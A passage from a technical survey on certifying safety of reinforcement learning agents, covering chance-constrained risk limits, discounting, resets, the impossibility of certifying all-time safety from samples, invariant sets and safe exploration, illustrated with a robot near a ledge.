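The average risk is useful for training but inefficient to test. For a finished policy, the zero-failure test needs only 59 runs. Showing from fall-free runs that the policy's average risk is at most 0.00005 would take about 60,000 runs, because a rare bad run might be unsafe from start to finish. A certifier who can run the finished policy should therefore count whole runs, and use Theorem 1 only when the evidence comes as an average.

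### Continuing tasks

A continuing task has no last step, and infinitely many equal weights have no finite total. Paternain and colleagues therefore use discounted weights, γ^t for step t, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). To protect the steps up to a chosen time T, set K = T and w′ = γ^T in the lemma. After multiplying both sides by 1 − γ, the condition is

(1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t(1 − qₜ) ≥ 1 − γ^T(1 − γ)δ.

If the discounted average risk is at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ, the agent stays safe up to time T with probability at least 1 − δ (Theorem 2).

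The factor γ^T(1 − γ) is step T's share of the total weight. The limit must be this small because all of the risk might fall at step T, where it affects the average least. The limits for δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000 are as follows.

| Weighting | Allowed average risk | Compared with the episodic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic, equal weights | 0.00005 | |
| Continuing, γ = 0.99 | 0.00000002 | about 2,300 times stricter |
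| Continuing, γ = 0.999 | 0.000018 | 2.7 times stricter |
| Continuing, γ = 0.9999 | 0.0000045 | 11 times stricter |

Paternain and colleagues use a discount of γ = 0.95 in their navigation task. With that discount, claiming safety over 1,000 steps would require a limit with 24 zeros after the decimal point.

The table suggests that there is a best discount, and calculus gives it. The logarithm of γ^T(1 − γ) is T ln γ + ln(1 − γ). Setting its derivative to zero gives T/γ = 1/(1 − γ), so

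γ = T/(T+1),

which for the robot is about 0.999. At this value the share of weight on step T is (T/(T+1))^T/(T+1), whereas in an episode it is 1/(T+1). Even with the best discount, the continuing constraint is therefore stricter by a factor of (1 + 1/T)^T. That is about 2.72 for 1,000 steps, and it approaches the constant e as T grows. With a lower γ, step T has too little weight. With a higher one, too much of the weight goes to steps after T, which the claim does not cover. At the best value about 37% of it still does.

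Designers often choose γ to suit the reward before considering safety. A γ of 0.99 is the best choice for a claim about 99 steps. A certifier who needs a claim about 1,000 steps should ask for a different discount in the safety constraint.

The discounted guarantee of Mestres and colleagues loosened from 5% to about 8.6% at γ = 0.999, for runs that end at step T. In a continuing task, keeping the episodic limit of 0.00005 at that discount would guarantee only 13.6%, because steps after T also carry weight.

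The follow-up paper *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) restates Theorem 2 as Proposition 1, but with a safety requirement too weak to rely on. It requires a discounted average safety of 1 − δ(1 − γ^T(1 − γ)), apparently because of a slip in rearranging the formula. This allows an average risk of almost the full 5%, which at γ = 0.99 is more than two million times the limit that the lemma supports. A policy could meet this requirement and still leave the safe set in every run.

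### What happens after the chosen time

The certifier can also bound the chance of a violation by any other time t by dividing the discounted average risk by the weight of step t, (1 − γ)γ^t. Suppose γ is 0.999 and a policy just meets the risk limit that guarantees at most a 5% chance of a violation by step 1,000. The bound is then about 2% at step 100 and 13.6% at step 2,000, and it reaches 100% shortly before step 4,000.

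A policy much worse than the ledge robot's can satisfy the constraint if it fails late enough. A robot certain to walk off the ledge at step 10,900 and never get up would pass, because all the steps from then on together have less than 0.0018% of the weight. The certificate for 1,000 steps would still be correct.

This also shows that Theorem 2 makes a stronger assumption than necessary. To guarantee that some policy meets the constraint, Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − γ^T(1 − γ)δ, here about 99.998%. The robot that falls at step 10,900 meets the constraint, but its probability of staying safe for all time is zero. A less contrived example is a robot on a ledge with a p of one in a billion. It is certain to fall eventually, yet its discounted average risk at γ = 0.999 is about 0.000001, well under the limit. The assumption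 is needed only to show that a suitable policy exists. A certifier who already has a policy with a low enough average risk can ignore it, because the proof that such a policy is safe up to T doesn't use it.

Paternain and colleagues also argue in their Remark 1 that episodic and discounted tasks are equivalent if the length of the episode is random. Suppose the last step N has a geometric distribution whatever the agent does, so N equals t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. The agent receives the reward of step t only if N is at least t, which has probability γ^t. The expected total reward of the episode therefore equals the expected discounted sum. The paper gives the probability that N is at least t as γ^t(1 − γ), which is the probability that N equals t, so its final formula is too small by a factor of 1 − γ.

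A constant factor does not change which policy is best, and Theorem 2 does not depend on the remark. But the remark could mislead someone converting a numerical limit from one form to the other, since the two differ by a factor of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The printed factor belongs to a related quantity, the discounted average risk, which is the chance that an inspector who looks at the agent once, at the random time N, finds it outside the safe set.

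### When one fall counts many times

The union bound adds up the risks of single steps, which gives the exact chance of a violation only if no run contains more than one unsafe step. If the steps are independent, the sum is only slightly too high. With a risk of 0.00005 at each of 1,000 steps, the sum is 5% and the true chance of a violation is about 4.9%. The bound becomes loose when unsafe steps cluster in the same run, as they do after a fall from the ledge.

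A ledge run has on average about a hundred times as many unsafe steps as the constraint allows, so the robot can take the ledge in only about one run in a hundred and must use the long route in the rest. Its violation probability is then about 0.01%. The claim allows 5%, and the robot could have stayed within that by taking the ledge every time. In a continuing task with γ = 0.999, a robot that always walks the ledge has a discounted average risk of about 1%, more than 500 times the limit.

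Chen and colleagues show that the designer loses at most λδT/(T+1) in reward this way, where λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the designer loosens the average constraint. If a ledge run earns one unit more than a run on the long route, the actual loss is 0.99 units per run and the bound is about 10, which is too loose to be much help here. In their navigation experiments, constraining the whole run gave a higher reward than constraining the average at the same level of safety.

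Counting only the moment of the fall solved the problem in the ledge example. Cordiano and colleagues do the same for any safe set by adding two binary variables to the state. The first, ξₜ, is 1 if every state up to step t is safe. The second, ψₜ = ξₜ₋₁ − ξₜ, is 1 only at the first unsafe step. A run has at most one first violation, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum exactly to the violation probability. The last step of the lemma's proof becomes an equality, and Theorem 1 now requires only a policy that meets the claim, rather than an exceptionally safe one. Anyone can compute both variables from a recorded run without knowing any transition probabilities.

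Counting first violations also helps in a continuing task, but discounting still makes the bound loose. The ledge robot's discounted average of first violations is about 0.00001 at γ = 0.999 and at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 the limit is 0.000018, so the robot passes, and the certifier can bound its risk over 1,000 steps at 2.7%. The true risk is 1%, again lower by a factor of about e. At γ = 0.99 the robot exceeds the limit by a factor of several hundred. Cordiano and colleagues avoid this problem by discounting the running costs but not the safety count, which then becomes a claim about all time.

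A learned policy can violate a constraint even when the constraint is exact. In a simulation by Cordiano and colleagues, a vehicle had to drive around an obstacle with at most a 10% chance of hitting it, and the designers had a model of the vehicle's motion. The measured collision rate was within 10% from 168 of 185 starting points, between 10% and 20% from 11, and higher from the remaining 6, reaching 71%. Cordiano and colleagues attributed such deviations to errors in the learned approximation or to too few training samples near the obstacle.

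Treating the whole run as one event has another drawback. Once a vehicle has hit the obstacle, the run already counts as a failure, so the best policy from then on takes the lowest-cost path, as happened in that simulation. The policy may also have a reason to fail deliberately, which a claim that allows 5% of runs to fail does not rule out. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), which derives the best policies under a whole-run constraint, warns that when every safe action has a high cost, these policies may choose actions that are likely to violate safety.

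*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) proposes to remove this incentive by optimising the cost over safe runs only. That makes the problem considerably harder, because it isn't obvious that adding a variable to the state and working backwards still solves it. The per-step average has an advantage here, since it counts every further unsafe step against the policy. It at least rewards a vehicle that can drive back out of a danger zone for leaving quickly. This makes no difference for a robot that cannot get up, so counting first violations is clearly better in that case.

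### A hundred episodes

Theorem 1 covers only one episode. If a robot has exactly a 5% chance of falling in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance that 10 episodes are all safe is about 60%. For 100 episodes, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the expected number of falls is five. The certificate for each episode is correct, but an owner who runs the robot for a few months will almost certainly see it fall.

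To be 95% sure of a hundred safe episodes, the designer needs a violation probability of about 0.051% in each episode. The limit on the average risk per step then falls from 0.00005 to about 0.0000005, roughly what Theorem 1 would require of a single episode of 100,000 steps. Splitting the work into episodes therefore changes the unit in which the certifier states the total risk but doesn't reduce that risk.

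The figure of 0.6% depends on the episodes being independent, which they are in the model because each one restarts in the same way with the same policy. In a real building, waxing the floor on Monday could raise the risk in every episode that week. If conditions vary like this and the certificate's 5% is an average over them, the chance of a hundred safe episodes can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. The expected number of falls is still five, because expected values add whether or not the episodes are independent, so it is the safer number to quote for a long period of use.

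### What a reset assumes

An episodic guarantee applies only to runs from the starting condition in the certificate. During testing, a technician can return the robot to the door with a full battery. In operation, the robot may start its next delivery wherever the last one ended, with less charge and perhaps facing the wrong way. If that start is more dangerous than the tested one, the 5% figure does not apply to it. The certifier can test from every possible start, or from the worst one if it is known.

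A reset also brings the agent back from failure. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that resetting is easy in a laboratory but often unsafe in a real system, and that resetting a live production system can be expensive. If a system is not reset for these reasons, an episodic claim about it covers at most its first episode.

They studied how an agent might learn without any resets. After some learning, the agent is in a new state, so its next steps provide an estimate of safety from that state, not the original one. They show that such estimates can still guide the learning in the right direction if the agent spends its time in similar places from either starting state. For this, they assume that the environment is ergodic, which here means that the agent's long-run distribution over states does not depend on where it began. The mixing time is the time it takes to get close to that distribution.

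The discounted average safety from two starting states can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the corresponding distributions of visited states. For the 1,000-step claim, this distance would have to be well below 0.000018. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' numerical example, with a mixing time of 50 steps and γ of about 0.99, the stated distance is 0.5, but the terms in their proof add up to 1, which is the largest possible value and therefore no restriction. They acknowledge that these results are not fully satisfactory numerically. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the distance, but eventually the allowed risk shrinks at the same rate.

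In their simulation, an agent found its way around obstacles in a single run of 2,000 steps without a reset. The share of safe steps stayed above the required 99% throughout, and they describe the agent as remaining safe. But the agent entered the obstacles on a few steps, so the run was unsafe by their own definition of safety over a whole run.

The assumption of ergodicity is false in the ledge example, because the robot cannot recover from a fall. Wachi and colleagues note that it fails in many practical applications because agents cannot recover from a catastrophe by themselves. Where the assumption does hold, it can rule out safety in the long run. If an environment has finitely many states, some of them unsafe, and the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, then it will eventually visit the unsafe ones, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

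## Certifying safety for all time

Some owners want a safety claim with no end date, for example because they plan to run a robot for years without a reset. No such claim can be true of a robot on the short route, because it survives k steps with probability (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows, however small p is. With p = 0.00001, its chance of survival is 99% for 1,000 steps, 37% for 100,000 and about 0.005% for a million. If p were one in a billion, a robot taking one step per second would have an even chance of lasting 22 years. Splitting the work into episodes does not reduce the risk.

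The robot can survive forever only if its risk per run falls toward zero. Suppose it takes the ledge on its first run, and on each later run takes it with half the probability of the run before. The expected number of ledge runs is then two, so the chance of ever falling is at most about 2%. With probability 1, the robot eventually stops taking the ledge and uses only the long route. In a finite MDP, any agent that stays safe forever must eventually keep to states and actions that carry no risk.

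### Where the agent has to settle

An invariant safe set is a set of safe states that an agent starting inside it will never leave if it follows some policy, regardless of random outcomes. For a fixed policy, this means that the set is closed: every transition from a state in the set with a probability above zero stays in the set. The states of the long route form a closed set of safe states.

Suppose a finite MDP has n safe states, the policy is fixed, and the agent cannot reach any closed set of safe states. Let s be any safe state that the agent can reach. The states it can reach from s cannot all be safe, because they would then form a closed set of safe states. So the shortest path from s to an unsafe state takes at most n steps. Let q be the smallest probability of any of these shortest paths. Since there are finitely many of them, q is above zero.

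So in every block of n steps, the agent leaves the safe set with probability at least q. The chance that it is still safe after m blocks is at most (1 − q)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. An agent therefore has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if it can reach a closed set of safe states.

By the same argument, an agent cannot wander forever among safe states outside every closed set. The chance of staying safe forever is therefore the chance of entering a closed set of safe states before leaving the safe set. If the robot crosses the ledge once, in 1,000 steps, and then stays in a wing of the building that has no ledges, that chance is 0.990. A claim for all time can allow a violation probability δ above zero, but the agent must take all of that risk before it enters a closed set of safe states.

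A learning agent changes its policy, so the certifier may want a version of the argument that covers every policy. The certifier starts with the safe set, removes each state in which every action has some chance of leading outside the set, and repeats this with the remaining states until no more drop out. The states that are left form the largest invariant safe set. If none are left, every action in every safe state has some chance of leading to an unsafe state or to a state that was removed earlier. A run of at most n such moves takes the agent out of the safe set. If no possible transition has a probability below p_min, this happens with probability at least p_min^n in every n steps, so no amount of learning can keep the agent safe forever.

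### What a million safe steps leave open

Whether a set is closed depends on which transitions have a probability of exactly zero. If the chance of leaving the set at each step is one in a billion instead of zero, the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps falls by only about one in a million, but the chance of staying safe for all time falls from 1 to 0.

This makes the claim impossible to certify from counts alone. Suppose a certifier watches a robot take N steps on a floor before deciding whether to certify that it will stay safe forever with probability at least 95%. Let c be the chance that the certifier certifies the robot when p is exactly zero. If the floor is slippery, so that p is above zero, the record looks the same unless the robot falls during the N steps, which happens with probability at most Np. The certifier therefore certifies the robot on the slippery floor with probability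 at least c − Np. That certificate is false, so the confidence error α must be at least c − Np.

This holds for every p above zero, so c cannot exceed α. A certifier who keeps the confidence error to 1% must therefore reject a perfectly safe robot at least 99% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the argument works for any N.

### Which objectives an agent can learn

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a general result of this kind about learning a policy. It covers objectives written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that describes runs using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". An objective is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run meets it. "Safe for 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" is not, because a run that has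 been safe so far may still fail.

They call an objective PAC-learnable if there is an algorithm that, in every MDP and for any accuracy ε and confidence error α, has probability at least 1 − α of finding a policy whose chance of meeting the objective is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples the algorithm needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/α and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities. They prove that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

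Their construction for the objective "never reach q" uses two MDPs, each with three states called g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second MDP swaps the two actions. In both MDPs, an agent that reaches h or q stays there forever. An agent that always takes the action leading to h is therefore safe forever, while one that always takes the other action is certain to end up in q.

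No policy can be more than 50% safe in both MDPs. The agent eventually leaves g, and the action that takes it to h in one MDP takes it to q in the other, so a policy's chances of safety in the two MDPs add up to 1.

Now suppose the learner sees N transitions. With probability at least (1 − p)^N, none of them leaves g, and the data are then the same in both MDPs. In at least one of the two, the learner must then pick a poor policy at least half the time (for any ε below 1/2). Its confidence error there is at least half of (1 − p)^N, which gives

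N ≥ ln(2α) / ln(1 − p).

For α = 5%, this is about 230,000 samples if p is one in 100,000 and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Any fixed number of samples is too few if p is small enough. For example, with a million samples and a p of one in a billion, the learner has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the agent leave g.

The theorem applies even to a learner that can try any action in any state any number of times, so neither resets nor better exploration would avoid the problem. A certifier who tests the robot in episodes, with a technician to pick it up, is no better able to make a claim about safety for all time than one who cannot reset it.

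Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on these two MDPs with the objective "eventually reach h", for values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms almost always found a good policy at each value if they had enough samples, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell whether an algorithm has had enough samples.

Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan proved a similar theorem at about the same time, which Yang and colleagues describe as a weaker version of their own. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) reproduces an even simpler example from Alur and his co-authors. The agent must stay in its starting state forever. One of its two actions leaves that state with probability p, and the other never does. Until the learner has seen a transition out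 of the state, it has no reason to prefer either action.

A certifier can avoid the theorem by making a weaker claim, such as safety up to a fixed time, with or without discounting. Limiting the long-run average of some cost is not an easy alternative, since Yang and colleagues note that average-reward objectives also lack guarantees unless the learner knows more about the environment. To certify safety for all time, the certifier has to add knowledge that did not come from the samples.

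### Knowing the support

If the certifier knows the support, the elimination procedure finds the largest invariant safe set without any samples. The certifier's list must include every possible transition, because a missing one can make the certificate false. It may also include impossible transitions, which can only make the certified set smaller. For the long route, the list would have to include every way a robot might end up on the ledge, such as a navigation error or a push from a passing trolley.

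Knowing the support is enough for a claim of certain safety, but not for a claim with a δ between 0 and 1. Suppose a single action leads from g to either h or q and otherwise leaves the agent in g, and the certifier knows that both exits are possible. If the probabilities are 9 in ten billion for h and 1 in ten billion for q, the agent has a 90% chance of staying safe forever. If the probabilities are swapped, the chance is 10%. A million samples would almost certainly contain no exits, so the certifier could not tell which figure was right.

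Perez and colleagues describe an algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) that learns LTL objectives with a PAC guarantee if the support of the transition probabilities is known. According to Yang and colleagues, the guarantee also depends on how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state, which, like the support, is generally unknown.

### Knowing the smallest probability

Another option is to assume a p_min, so that an exit from the set cannot be arbitrarily rare. Enough visits without an exit then rule one out, and the number needed is calculated in the same way as for unseen falls on the ledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* uses this test to decide whether a simulated run is stuck in a closed set, and pools the visits from all runs to save time.

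The certifier may then claim that the robot will never leave the set, but this claim depends on p_min being correct. The table shows how many visits without an exit are needed to rule out an exit with 99% confidence. The last column gives the chance that the certifier would judge the ledge perfectly safe, though its true p is 0.00001.

| Assumed p_min | Visits needed without an exit | Chance that the ledge passes |
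|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 95.5% |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 460,515 | 1% |

The assumption is true only in the bottom row, and the confidence error is really 1% only there. In the top row, the certifier would almost always certify that a robot on the ledge is safe forever, although the robot has a 50% chance of falling within about 69,000 steps.

A certifier checking many cells does not have to split α among them, provided the set is chosen before the data are collected. Suppose p_min is 0.01, the long route has 1,000 cells, and the robot visits each cell once per run. The certifier requires 459 visits to each cell without an exit. If the set is not closed, at least one cell has an exit, and the chance that that cell passes is at most 1%, so 459 runs are enough. With a p_min of 0.00001, the certifier needs 460,515 runs, which would take almost 15 years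 at one step per second.

### Knowing how long a run takes to settle

Perez and colleagues replace p_min with the ε-recurrence time, which describes whole runs rather than single transitions. Under a fixed policy, a recurrent set is a set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some recurrent set twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all policies that choose a fixed action in each state. A run of T steps under such a policy therefore usually shows which states the agent will stay in forever.

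On the ledge, the only such set consists of the fallen state, because every walking robot eventually falls. With ε = 5%, the recurrence time is about 300,000 steps. A certifier who knows this figure knows, in effect, how long a slow danger takes to appear.

Given an upper bound on T, their algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/α and the numbers of states and actions. It does not need to be given the support. To keep the agent exploring, however, it treats any action that has not been tried often enough as if it led to success, so a robot learning this way would head for the ledge because nobody had been there.

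The required number of visits is large even in small examples. One of their experiments has 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19 steps, with ε = 5% and α = 10%. Their formula requires about 71 million visits to each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 30 percentage points of the best one. This took about 40 minutes in simulation. Every run they observed ended with an optimal policy, so the formula probably requires far more visits than necessary.

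Perez and colleagues also give an upper bound on the recurrence time that the certifier can compute from p_min and the number of states. In the same example, where every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. Deriving T from p_min is therefore hopeless in all but the smallest environments, and the certifier would need some separate reason to believe that runs settle quickly.

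### Where p_min could come from

The certifier cannot determine p_min from the data, because the smallest recorded frequency gives no information about transitions that have not yet occurred, which are the ones that matter here.

If the environment is a simulator, someone can read its code to find p_min, a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. If the simulator draws each transition from a single 32-bit random number, that bound is about one in 4.3 billion. But ruling out an unseen transition with 99% confidence would then take about 20 billion visits to each state-action pair, and anyone who can read the code can probably work out directly which transitions are possible.

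In the physical world, engineers can sometimes argue that a transition is impossible, for example because a wall stands in the way. Arguing that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.00001 per step seems much harder. The value of p_min also depends on how the designer describes the environment. Dividing the floor into smaller cells spreads the same movements over more transitions, so each becomes less likely. If positions are continuous, any exact next position typically has a probability of zero, so no p_min exists.

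The assumption may be mild for a board game, but for a robot in a building it rules out every kind of accident rarer than p_min, and over an unlimited time such accidents determine whether the robot survives. Researchers often describe the assumption as mild, as *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) does, because it restricts only transitions that are already possible.

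*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* acknowledges that parameters like p_min are usually unknown, and proposes an algorithm that guesses p_min in stages. The algorithm assumes only that the states and actions are known and that it can simulate runs from the initial state. In stage k, it uses 2^−k as its guess for p_min, its accuracy and its confidence error. The guess eventually falls below the true p_min (at stage 17 if p_min is 0.00001), and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Because the confidence errors have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong. The accuracy also eventually becomes finer than the gap between the best policy and the second best, so after some finite stage the algorithm produces only optimal policies.

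The learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage. The paper derives a worst-case bound on the gap, assuming rational probabilities. For three states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.00001, the bound guarantees optimal policies only from about stage 218 on. Learning was much quicker on nine standard test models, where the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. In one of these models, the Dining Philosophers, the upper and lower bounds on the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16. An owner could thus have an excellent policy long before anyone could certify it. Even those upper and lower bounds are valid only if the current guess for p_min is at or below the true value.

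### Certifying that the agent arrives

An agent that starts outside an invariant safe set has to reach that set before it can be safe forever. Akshay and colleagues study how to use only samples from an unknown finite MDP to certify that an agent following a fixed policy reaches a target set with probability 1.

The certificate is a function called a ranking supermartingale. It gives each state a nonnegative number V(s), which outside the target must fall by at least some fixed amount on average at each step. The average can't keep falling forever without going below zero, so the agent reaches the target with probability 1. The natural choice for V(s) is the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by exactly 1 on average at each step.

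They first prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to find such a certificate, or even to check one, within a number of samples that depends only on α and the size of the MDP. In their example, the last transition before the target is very rare. A learner that has not seen it cannot rule out that the target is unreachable.

A guarantee is possible if p_min is known. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and computes V from the estimates. Let η be an upper bound on the total error in those estimates, and B the largest value of V. The average of V over the next states is then off by at most Bη. If Bη is below 1, V still falls on average under the true probabilities, so the certificate is valid in the real environment.

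Knowing p_min is needed only to guarantee in advance that enough samples will bring Bη below 1. A certifier who can sample every state can estimate the probabilities, bound η at the chosen confidence and check whether Bη is below 1. If it is, the certificate holds without any p_min. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the check may still be failing when the certifier stops collecting data.

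Reaching a target is easier to certify than safety because it depends on transitions that exist, and one observation shows that a transition exists. A rare, unexpected transition does no harm if the agent can still reach the target afterward. This is why the certificate requires that the agent can reach the target from every state. If a robot can fall and never get up, no such certificate exists, even if the robot never goes near the ledge. The certifier could leave the fallen state out of the model only by assuming that the robot cannot reach it.

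Their main theorem assumes that the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. It therefore guarantees that a good policy will be certified, while the check on Bη protects against certifying a bad one. The number of samples is polynomial in D/(p_min/2)^D, where D is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target from the farthest state. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, the total error in the estimates would have to be below about 10^−14. D is also unknown, so the learner can only replace it with the number of states minus one.

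In tests on seven small MDPs, the condition on Bη held in four. In the other three, a rare step towards the target made B very large, up to about 10,700 in an MDP with 100 states. The certificates were valid in all seven, so the condition is stricter than necessary. Akshay and colleagues could check this because they knew the true probabilities, but a certifier who didn't know them would have had to reject the certificates for those three MDPs.

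Reaching the target is also only part of a safety claim. The agent must stay safe on the way, which Akshay and colleagues leave to future work. The target must also be closed, meaning that the agent cannot leave it once inside, and this again depends on which transitions are impossible.

### Known dynamics with an unknown disturbance

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, combine arrival and invariance into one certificate for all time. In their setting the next state is f(x, d), where x is the current state and d is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The certifier knows the continuous function f and the bounded set D of possible disturbances, but not how likely each disturbance is. Disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, which has full support, meaning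 that every region of D, however small, has a probability above zero.

They prove that a bounded, closed safe set (closed means that it includes its boundary) contains a starting state with a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if it contains a robust invariant set. The system never leaves a robust invariant set once inside, whatever disturbances in D occur. Robust invariant sets are the continuous counterpart of the closed sets in a finite MDP.

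To prove this, let m be the highest chance of staying safe forever from any starting state, and suppose m is above zero. For a state with this chance, m is the average of the chances from its possible next states. None of these is higher than m, so with probability 1 the next state also has chance m. A system that starts in one of these safest states therefore stays among them with probability 1, and since all of them are safe, m is 1. Now suppose that some disturbance in D could push the system out of this set. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would also push it out, and together they have a probability above zero. This contradicts the system staying in the set with probability 1, so no disturbance in D can push it out.

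The certificate follows the same division. First, the certifier computes a robust invariant set from f and D, without any samples. Then it uses a sample of disturbances to find a function h that is positive only at safe states and, with probability at least 1 − ε, grows by a fixed factor at each step outside the invariant set. Since h has an upper limit, the system must reach the invariant set within some number of steps K if h grows by this factor at every step until then. The chance of staying safe forever is therefore at least (1 − ε)^K, with confidence 1 − α. This requires (2/ε)(ln(1/α) + m′) samples, where m′ is the number of adjustable coefficients.

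In one example, the safe set is a disc and the invariant set covers 10% of it. With ε = 3% and α = 0.1%, Wu and colleagues certified starting points in about 87% of the disc. The guaranteed probability of staying safe fell from 97% for points that need one step to reach the invariant set to 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. From one starting point, they guaranteed safety forever with probability at least 94%. An earlier method of theirs, which does not use an invariant set, multiplies its bound by 0.97 at every step, so the bound is below 5% after 100 steps.

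By their formula, this example takes only about 1,500 samples, far fewer than the ledge, because the certifier knows f. From one observed gust, it can work out how the system would have responded in every state, whereas one step on the ledge gives information about only one cell, unless the certifier knows that other cells are similar.

A certificate is valid as long as D contains every disturbance that can occur. Full support is needed only for the other direction of the theorem, that safety forever is impossible without a robust invariant set. In many standard noise models, no bounded D contains every possible disturbance. For example, a Gaussian disturbance can take any value, so if one is added to the state at every step, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set.

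Including very unlikely disturbances in D can greatly shrink the largest robust invariant set. In the disc example, the state moves towards or away from the centre depending on d, which lies between −1 and 1. The simulated distribution allows values near the ends of this range, but the chance of a disturbance larger than 0.5 in either direction is less than one in a trillion. If disturbances could never exceed 0.5, the largest robust invariant set would cover 60% of the disc instead of 10%. No realistic sample could justify that smaller range, because even a billion observations would almost certainly include nothing beyond 0.5, even though larger disturbances are possible. The certifier would have to show that the system's construction prevents them.

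## Gathering data without causing the harm

When a system's construction doesn't settle whether it is safe, the certifier has to collect data, which for the ledge means sending a robot along it. At the true p, the robot has a 44% chance of falling during the 58,400 steps of its zero-failure test. Nobody can justify running that test without already knowing that the ledge is fairly safe, which is what the test was supposed to establish. The same circularity arises whenever certifying an action requires data from taking it.

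Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an environment without breaking the safety constraint along the way. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that an agent that knows nothing about where its actions lead can't safely take even the first one.

### Two actions and a trap

A trap is a state that the agent cannot leave. Suppose a robot in a corridor can either wait or go through an unmarked door. If it waits, it stays in the corridor and earns half a point per step. In building A, the door leads to a workshop, where the robot earns one point per step forever. In building B, it leads to an open lift shaft, a trap where the robot earns nothing. The robot knows all of this except which building it is in.

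While the robot waits, it observes the same things in both buildings, so the chance c that it ever opens the door is the same in both. It therefore ends up in the trap in building B with probability c and misses the best policy in building A with probability 1 − c. These probabilities add to 1, so a learner that limits its risk of the trap to 5% has at least a 95% chance of missing the best policy in building A.

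Every transition here has probability 0 or 1, so the difficulty doesn't come from rare events, and knowing that p_min is 1 doesn't help the certifier. In the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues, no fixed number of samples was enough, even though the learner could try every action as often as it liked. Here one sample is enough, but taking it causes the harm.

With a reset, a robot that falls into the trap loses only that episode. A robot with 1,000 episodes can open the door in the first and use what it learns in the other 999. It can also keep the probability of a violation within 5% in every episode by opening the door with probability 5% each time until it has done so once. On average, it learns which building it is in after 20 episodes, and in building B it has fallen exactly once by then. In a continuing task, the 5% limit applies to the robot's entire run, so 95% of robots never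 find out what is behind the door.

(The reset rescues the robot's earnings but does nothing for anyone standing at the bottom of the shaft. If the safety claim covers the whole learning period, resets don't make it any easier.)

To do better, the agent needs information about the door before opening it. Most methods below get this information by assuming that the door resembles something the agent has already tried.

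### Exploring only where return is likely

Most exploration algorithms assume that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call this condition ergodicity (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the term for a different condition) and note that physical systems rarely satisfy it. They therefore require the agent to remain able to return with at least a chosen probability.

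Their agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. It leaves a home state under an outbound policy, and at a random time T somebody recalls it. The outbound policy is safe if there is a return policy for which

E[ P(the agent gets home from its state at time T) ] ≥ r,

where the average covers both the belief and the outbound journey, and r is the required chance of return. (They write this as δ, so their δ is a chance of success.) The violation probability is then at most 1 − r. There is no separate confidence error, because the belief already accounts for the uncertainty about the transition probabilities. If the belief is badly wrong, so is the guarantee.

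The agent must use the same return policy for every environment in its belief. Suppose the way home is up the stairs on one map and down the stairs on another, and the wrong choice ends in a trap. Both maps have a way home, but a robot that considers them equally likely has only a 50% chance of taking it.

Planning on an average of the possible maps can also understate the risk of getting stuck. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal odds. On the averaged map, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get up eventually. In fact, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck at the bottom however often it tries.

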